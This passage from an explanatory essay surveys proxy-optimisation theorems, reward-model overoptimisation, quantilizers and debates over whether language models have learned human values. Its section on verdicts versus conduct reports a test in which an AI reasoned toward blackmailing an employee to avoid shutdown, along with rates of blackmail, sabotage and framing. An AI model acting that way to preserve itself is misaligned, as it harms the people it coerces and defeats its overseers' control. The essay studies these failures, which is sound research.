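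Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each switch makes one of them go straight or turn. If both turn, they crash. The table's last three columns show a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all four settings equally likely.

| Setting | Human value | Proxy value | Probability at $k=0$ | At $k=10$ | At $k=50$ |
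|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |
| **Expected human value** | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but an agent with enough power will almost always crash the trains. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the researchers would have to rule out even an error rate of one in a million.

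The test can be a little looser if people rate some states as perfect. If $f$ also takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, so β must be at least $(p+1)/|X|$, where $p$ is the number of perfect states. This is partly a result of the strict definition of "catastrophic". If people rated "both straight" at 1, a proxy that gave 1 to both that setting and the crash wouldn't count as catastrophic, because some optimisers would leave the trains on the straight track, even though others would crash them.

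In the second theorem, the world has $n$ continuous variables, each between 0 and 1, and value functions are continuous with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A proxy now passes if the probability that it differs from $f$ by more than α at a randomly sampled state is below β. However small α and β are, and whatever $f$ is, some catastrophic proxy passes.

The proof adds a thin spike to $f$ at its worst state. Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1 and people like warmth, so $f(x)=x$. Let α be 0.1 and β be 1%, with test settings drawn evenly along the dial. The proxy follows $f$ but levels off at 0.05 and 0.95. Between 0 and 0.003, it instead climbs to 1 as the setting approaches 0. A dip 0.006 wide in the middle of the dial keeps its minimum at 0. The proxy is wrong by more than 0.1 on less than 0.9% of the dial, so it passes. Its highest point is at 0, so the agent turns the heating off.

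The theorem allows the error to spike as steeply as necessary. If the error could change only gradually from one state to the next, a large error would have to cover a large region, and sampling would probably find it. This limit would help much less with many variables than with one, because a region that spans half the range of each of 20 variables takes up less than a millionth of the whole space.

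### Features missing from the proxy

Designers are more likely to leave something out of a proxy than to build in a spike. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features, all of which people want more of. The proxy increases with each feature it includes and omits at least one. Resources are limited, increasing any feature uses some of them, and each feature has a lower bound.

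"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. If such a feature were still above its bound, the machine could reduce it a little more, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and raise its score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four values. None can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the system raises both to 7.07 and cuts the other two to zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

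Driving a feature to its lower bound isn't always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below any given level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

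Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. The argument uses a world with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. True utility is $x+y$, and a state is affordable if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6. Because beauty is hard to measure, the machine maximises happiness alone. It lowers $y$ to 0, where $2^y$ is 1, which leaves 19 for $2^x$. Happiness rises to $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25, but total utility falls from 6 to 4.25. The best attainable state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64.

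Compactness is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm. If the same world starts at (2, 2), the same optimisation again ends at a utility of 4.25, up from 4. The theorem would guarantee a terrible result only if beauty could fall far enough below zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a floor. Replacing $x+y$ with $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$ ranks all states the same way but keeps utility between 0 and 1. Maximising happiness still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but compactness no longer holds.

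Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound now, and every affordable state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

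Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state contains some beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), which matches what happens in each case. Changing to a utility function with a floor does not affect either condition, since Actual Balance depends only on how states rank and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the machine will drive every unmentioned feature to its lower bound, it takes one step to conclude that the result is worse than the present. The assumption's merit is that people can judge whether it is true in a given case. For example, they can judge whether a university department would be worse off if its papers had no significance, however many it published. Neth adds that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

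### The right features with the wrong weights

A proxy can be catastrophic even if it includes every feature people care about. In a third theorem, Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase with each of these features but may trade them off differently than people do. If the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people assign a value of η or less to some point on the Pareto frontier, where more of one feature always means less of another. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

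How accurate the weights must be depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the machine in Neth's world maximises $wx + y$, counting happiness $w$ times as much as beauty, while true utility weights them equally.

| Weight on happiness, $w$ | Final state $(x, y)$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 4 | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 |
| 10 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
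| 19 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling a weight by mistake lowers true utility by only 0.17 here. From a starting point of (3, 3), optimisation is beneficial if the weight is less than four times its correct value and harmful if it is more. Any proxy that values both features achieves at least 4.25, while the worst possible state, (0, 0), has a utility of 0. A proxy that trades features off wrongly can be fully catastrophic only if there is a possible state that, compared with any other, is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one. Cross and colleagues say such cases are possible but not very natural.

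### Would training find a bad proxy?

These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy is unnatural and that they would expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned given a strong test.

Trained models tend towards simple functions, but this doesn't settle the matter, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, as it did for the accounts of Viktor. Cross and colleagues therefore say that estimating the odds would need an assumption about which language matches a real training process. A preference for simplicity also may not help. It counts against spikes, which take extra code to describe, but it favours leaving features out, because a program that ignores beauty is shorter than one that includes it.

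Some ordinary mistakes do as much damage as a spike. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose terminal goal gives a large reward, $M$, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long time in a common state. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of $M/20$ at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the terminal one. Suppose $M$ is 100 and each visit to the terminal goal leads to a thousand steps in the common state, which gives no reward. Pursuing the terminal goal then yields about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 according to the proxy, so the agent stays there forever and never reaches the terminal goal. A learner could easily make this mistake, because people's ordinary choices rarely show whether they value something as a means or as an end.

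Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with virtually any proxy that scores outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and we want at least an even chance of a safe result. The proxy must then contain at least

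$$\frac{1}{10^{-6}}\left(0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}}\right) \approx 9 \text{ million bits}$$

of information about the designers' values. The part in brackets, about 9 bits, is the cost of steering towards a safe outcome. The factor of a million arises because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designers need a long list of alternatives.

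The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other, which rules out learning from examples. Yao's theorems about the rarity of safe behaviour relied on a similar assumption. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous. But their bound depends on how attainable the easiest group is. If an agent running a power grid can nearly always bring about some version of "the grid works as it did last year", the bound in this example drops from 9 million bits to about 9.

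### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a chatbot optimises a learned proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They then optimised a chatbot's replies against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-$n$).

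The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from where it started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

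The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true values of replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

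$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large enough not to matter, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 5.2 standard deviations. A thousand times as many raise the limit only to 6.4.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. Growth in line with $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but extra data clearly brings sharply diminishing returns. These experiments measure agreement with another model, not with people, and their worst possible outcome is a poor reply.

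### When a penalty on change is not enough

Developers often penalise a chatbot's KL divergence from its original behaviour during training, hoping to stop it from exploiting the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

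Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The proxy then overrates only one in $10^{18}$ of the original chatbot's replies by more than a million. If training raises that rate to one in 10,000, the average proxy score rises by at least 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two replies, because the chatbot behaves as before 99.99% of the time. Yet its replies are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the error is heavy-tailed but true utility is not, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in utility.

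If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the paper proves the opposite, that relaxing the penalty makes utility grow without limit. Two reward models tested in the paper seemed light-tailed. A search for text that would fool one of them found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.

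This makes the falling curves of Gao and colleagues harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on utility. Their example is a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary replies with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving quality.

### Limiting the search

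If the proxy can't be perfect, designers can instead optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy with very little information still improves on the starting point if it is done gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' law, but designers can't learn from it which proxy to use or how gently to optimise it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the features the proxy omits constant, or letting people revise the proxy as the world changes. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, and if they could do that they wouldn't need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimization when things start getting worse. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, but they could see where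 the peak was because they had the gold score. Outside an experiment, people have to notice the decline themselves, and the harm may be delayed or have other causes.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the search in advance by picking at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions instead of taking the one with the highest score. At the junction with 20 switches, a maximiser with one catastrophic error in its proxy is certain to crash the trains. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses among about 10,500 settings, so its chance of a crash is about one in 10,500.

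This makes average error useful again. Picking from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$, so

$$\text{expected error of the chosen action} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average error over all actions}}{q}.$$

When $q$ is 1% and the average error is 0.001, the expected error is at most 0.1. The accuracy required therefore depends on how hard the machine searches. The cap also prevents the trick with heavy-tailed errors, which made an extremely rare reply $10^{14}$ times as likely, because a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% can make that reply at most 100 times as likely.

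The quantilizer usually misses the best action, just as it usually avoids the worst mistakes. This protection works only if randomly chosen actions are nearly always harmless, and the risk adds up over repeated choices. If the junction agent made 10,000 independent choices, its chance of causing at least one crash would be over 60%.

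## Have language models already learned the target function?

The learners in earlier sections had to infer people's values from choices or ratings, mostly from scratch. Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and how they ought to behave. Some researchers therefore think these models already contain a usable version of the target function, which anyone can consult by typing a question.

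### The case that they have

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguishes a machine that merely understands human values from an explicit function that people can use to judge how good an outcome is. A machine with only that understanding might lie about human values or stay silent. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally asked for. Barnett concluded that it was on the way to providing such a function, with accuracy approaching an average person's, and expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model how good a described outcome was and use the answer as a value. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

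In 2014 Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote it would have to define it in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. A language model, by contrast, learns the word from the many ways people use it. Developers can now describe in English how they want the model to behave and train it on examples that fit the description. Even enthusiasts tend to call the problem tractable rather than solved, because users can still trick models into ignoring this training.

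If Barnett is right, values have a short description for a machine that can query a language model. A commenter on the post imagined a program that calls GPT to find out what is good. Another replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody would regard as progress. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a model can process a whole plan before evaluating it. But it does show that a short program's judgments are only as good as those of the model or person it calls.

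Barnett considers the objection that human-level judgement isn't good enough, and finds a higher standard unreasonable. I think the right standard depends on what the function is for. Human-level judgement may be fine for checking plans that a person could have thought of. But a machine that searches millions of plans for the one with the highest score is likely to find one that scores better than it should, as it would with any other proxy.

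### What did earlier writers predict?

Much of the dispute is about whether GPT-4 should have surprised anyone. Barnett was arguing against Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that AI would be hard to align with human values. According to Barnett, they had expected that writing down a function that matches human judgement would be hard, and that getting a machine to maximise it would be a separate difficulty. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In both stories, an instruction leaves out most of what the person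 wants and is followed literally, a mistake GPT-4 rarely made.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered, he argued, because designers would have to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and having it in the machine's predictions would not help. Barnett's claim was about a function that people could consult, and he denied having said that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

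Barnett seems right that AI came to understand what people want earlier than MIRI expected. In the paper that opened this discussion of value learning, Soares warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that they had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match humans at science in general. But Soares's comparison with contraception in the same paper shows that MIRI already distinguished knowing what people want from wanting it. How reassuring this early progress is depends on whether people can use that understanding to build a safe machine, which MIRI's side doubted.

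### Knowing what is good and doing it

A language model can give good answers about values and still behave badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an AI system's reasoning from a test with a fictional scenario, in which the system learned that an employee called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The system wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail". It then reasoned that it had to act, because its main task was to serve American interests and it couldn't do so once it was shut down.

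The same network computes one function that maps a description of an act to a verdict and another that maps a situation to an act. Fitting one closely doesn't guarantee that the other agrees with it. The blackmail case is evidence that good verdicts are not enough to ensure good acts, but it is not evidence against Barnett's argument, which is about the verdicts.

Some people doubt that the distinction is so clear. One commenter on Barnett's post asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and what evidence would count either way. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models care about our preferences. Kovarik thought the difficulty was making powerful systems care robustly, so that they pursue nothing else, extend our preferences correctly to new cases, and still behave well under much stronger optimisation.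 Put this way, much of the disagreement is about generalisation, which experiments can examine.

Yudkowsky also objected that a model's predictions of how people talk about morality are the wrong target to give a superintelligence. A better target would be something like having a low impact on the world, but Yudkowsky thought the training data lacked such concepts because people don't have those values. A commenter pointed out that people do write about them, so a model can learn what they mean. That seems correct, though a model probably understands a rarely discussed concept less reliably than it understands happiness.

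### Is deep learning just function approximation?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training changes to reduce the loss on a set of examples, so it is literally a function approximator. A network can replace the table used in Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, which stores the estimated value of each action in each state. The table is useless for a game such as Pong, where the exact positions and speeds of the ball and paddles almost never recur. In 2013, in an early success with video games, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used a network instead, which could estimate the value of a move in a new position from similar positions in its training.

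Some people think machine learning should be described as the textbooks describe it, as a way of fitting curves, because words such as "training" and "reward" suggest an animal that may turn on its keepers. Yudkowsky has warned that training on a loss function, however exact, doesn't create a machine that keeps pursuing that loss function in new surroundings. People who think in terms of curves would agree but find this hardly alarming, because nobody expects the best straight line through some points to contain the instruction "minimise squared error". They would worry more about approximating the wrong function. If a network learns how each action affects a bank balance, and a search procedure then picks the action with the highest predicted balance, the procedure may well select fraud even though the network has worked as intended.

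Critics reply that the description is too general to be reassuring, because almost anything a computer does, including planning, is a function from inputs to outputs. A network that plays chess well probably looks ahead in some way, since it is hard to see how else it could play well, and a function can also involve searching for ways to achieve a goal. Those who favour the description generally admit this, but think it more likely that people will build agents deliberately, with networks as components.

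Another objection is that modern training often has no fixed set of examples to fit. In some methods, a model writes answers, another model grades them, and the first model learns from the grades and writes new answers. The examples then depend on what the model has learned so far. Each step still fits a function to data, but the guarantees of PAC learning don't apply to the process as a whole because they assume that all examples come from one distribution.

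### What the description leaves open

Function approximation predicts that a well-fitted network will do well on new inputs resembling its examples. It says much less about other inputs. Suppose Marta tells a machine that quietness ratings of 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her. Both of these functions fit her answers exactly:

$$f(q) = q, \qquad g(q) = q + 0.1\,q(q-1)(q-2).$$

Between 0 and 2, $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than 0.04. At a rating of 10, $f$ gives 10 and $g$ gives 82. More answers between 0 and 2 would help tell them apart only if Marta could report her values very precisely.

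To predict whether a network will learn $f$, we need to know which functions its training process finds, and we have no general theory of this. VC dimension doesn't help, because large networks can fit almost any labels and still generalise well on real data. Description length is also unreliable, though most people would bet on $f$ because it is simpler. For example, one rule checks whether twenty particular digits in a string of a hundred zeros and ones include an odd number of ones. This rule fits in a sentence, but it is hard to learn by ordinary training, especially if some of the examples are wrong. Yet networks have learned to predict how proteins fold, which looks far more complicated. The estimate of 69 examples per bit was for a learner that could search through every program, so we can't use it to predict which program a network will learn.

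An experiment at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shows the same ambiguity in the training of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before the usual fine-tuning for good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents had discussed. The fine-tuning examples did not determine the values by themselves, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a model's values from that data. But it also means that developers can influence the values that fine-tuning leaves undetermined.

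### How well do models predict people's judgements?

Before asking whether a model predicts people well, we need to know how predictable they are. Suppose that for every pair of chatbot replies, 75% of people prefer one and 25% the other. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625,$$

while a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 75% of the time. In this case 75% is a perfect score, and the model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. A reward model's accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how much people disagree.

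Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested whether more data and larger models bring better predictions. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They then measured the loss on other people's data sets:

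| What the test measures | Effect of more data and larger models |
|---|---|
| Spotting deliberate flaws, such as planted errors or irrelevant answers | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Preferring correct answers in subjects like maths and coding | Loss fell on more of the tests as models grew |
| Matching the subjective preferences of people or AI judges | No clear trend |

The last row is the closest to value learning, and its result is discouraging. In a smaller comparison, models with 7 billion parameters each learned from 800,000 pairs from a single site. They predicted which reply chatbot users had preferred with 55% accuracy when trained on Reddit, 60% on Quora and 63% on StackExchange, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores could mean that the models failed to learn much about users' preferences, or that users were close to evenly split on many pairs.

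Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the explanation. As training went on, features such as length had less influence on their models, while some of the subjective tests rewarded those features. If we call a liking for long answers a bias, the larger models were improving and the tests were at fault, but if we call it a preference, the models were wrong about what people want. The votes can't show which description is right, just as Viktor's purchases couldn't show whether he valued cigarettes.

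A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted chatbot users' preferences as well as one trained on the whole site. Some ability to judge answers evidently transfers across subjects. It may be little more than the ability to recognize correct and clear answers, which is useful but covers a small part of what people value.

A later experiment got higher accuracy on a subjective task. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 63% for chatbot replies, because the data set had been filtered partly by the size of the vote gap, which probably removed many close calls.

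They then tested whether more accurate judges train better story-writing models. The large judge served as the reference in place of human readers, and smaller judges learned to imitate it. Each small judge then trained a story-writing model by choosing between pairs of its stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models they trained reached a lower peak quality, as rated by the reference.

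Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60% to 83%. The writer trained by this judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer had reached at the same point with the untrained judge. With a trained judge of the same size that gave only verdicts, the writer's rating peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not explain the difference, and a limited check with another reference judge was inconclusive. Larger judges tended to train better writers, but accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not predict what would happen once a writer started optimising against the judge, which is when overoptimisation occurs.

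### Does training in good behaviour carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues studied the step from verdicts to conduct. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and tested it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Averaged over these tests, it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of data:

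| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final revision to fit Anthropic's principles | Similar | 19% |

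(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Training on advice to users worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, even though in the advice the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. A simple version of the approximation picture would instead predict that the examples most similar to the tests help most. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons matter more than the actions. This makes sense if we ask which functions fit the data. An AI that declines to blackmail an engineer may be following a rule about engineers, emails that look like a trap, or harming people. An explanation rules out most of these at once, as it would if Marta told the machine she had picked the cabin because it was quiet.

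Training on situations that resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included situations like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on situations like those in a test can therefore hide a problem without removing it, much as the tank classifier did well on photographs taken in the same weather as its training set.

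Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This supports the view that language models contain usable knowledge of human values, since a modest amount of text seems to have been enough to make them act on it.

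It is less clear what the models learned. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the name ought to be irrelevant. After training on the documents, models' answers about what Claude believes also differed from their answers about what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that a model might have learned a proxy that merely correlated with ethical values in these settings. Training may also have made the models better at noticing tests. Their training text was written before the blackmail scenario became public, so they couldn't have recognised that scenario, but they might still have recognised its type.

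*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that such successes are not flukes. AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so the agents could tell when a method was working.

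Alignment training has a worse record in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found the advice data after trying many variants that worked less well. But Anthropic had been using their methods in every model released since Claude Opus 4.5, so the methods evidently did not eliminate the problem. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers therefore have less evidence about which function a model has learned.

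Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. These views are compatible partly because the most important inputs may be missing from any training set. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely collect examples of what a system does when it has a real chance of escaping their control. They can train it on safe inputs and simulations, but must then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a situation it has never been in, where a single error could be catastrophic.

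## What do critics say the function model leaves out?

Some critics would object even if researchers solved every problem described so far and a machine learned a function that predicted each choice its user would make. Some doubt that there is a single function to learn, others think the function has the wrong inputs, and others ask what gives anyone the authority to choose the data.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the broadest case. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

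- People act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as they can, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

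Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four as general claims. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value for another, such as travel planning, so the model may work for Marta's holidays.

### Choices without reasons

Suppose Ben and Chloe both prefer the train to the plane, Ben because it is cheaper and Chloe because it emits less carbon. Their choices have matched on every trip so far. Then the airline halves its fares, and Ben starts flying while Chloe doesn't. A learner that had recorded only their choices would have had no basis for predicting that they would diverge.

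Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, humour and health, also describe what they evaluate. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts, so a learner that ignores the reasons will often extend the preferences in ways those people would reject.

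Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that utility theory treats preferences as units "with no internal structure". A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but a utility function records only which desire prevails. Sotala also describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand that they will get the tray with two. A learner that assumed these choices reflected the children's preferences would conclude that they like having fewer treats.

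Sotala's legal example is harder for the function model to handle. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A learner that knew only the old rule would have kept planes from flying over private land. Better data could have revealed Chloe's attitude to carbon, but before aeroplanes few people can have had any view about flights over farms. People had no settled preference that a function could approximate until they had thought about the question.

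Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The second stage can depend on the context and can leave some options unranked. The first stage may take much thought. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what the other person is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone contain too little information to teach a machine such concepts, and suggest that language models could supply approximate versions.

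In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment requires communication in language. People use language to explain their goals as precisely as they need to, and parents use it to pass values on to children, who are also intelligent agents that nobody fully controls. These uses of language are good evidence for LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values, but they don't show that nothing else could work.

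### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to replace preferences with "thick models of value", structured representations that restrict what can count as a value. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. The models should distinguish lasting values from addictions, fads and social pressure, and record how values support one another.

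Critics think writing principles in plain English isn't enough. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. The instruction doesn't specify which, so a model may respond differently next time.

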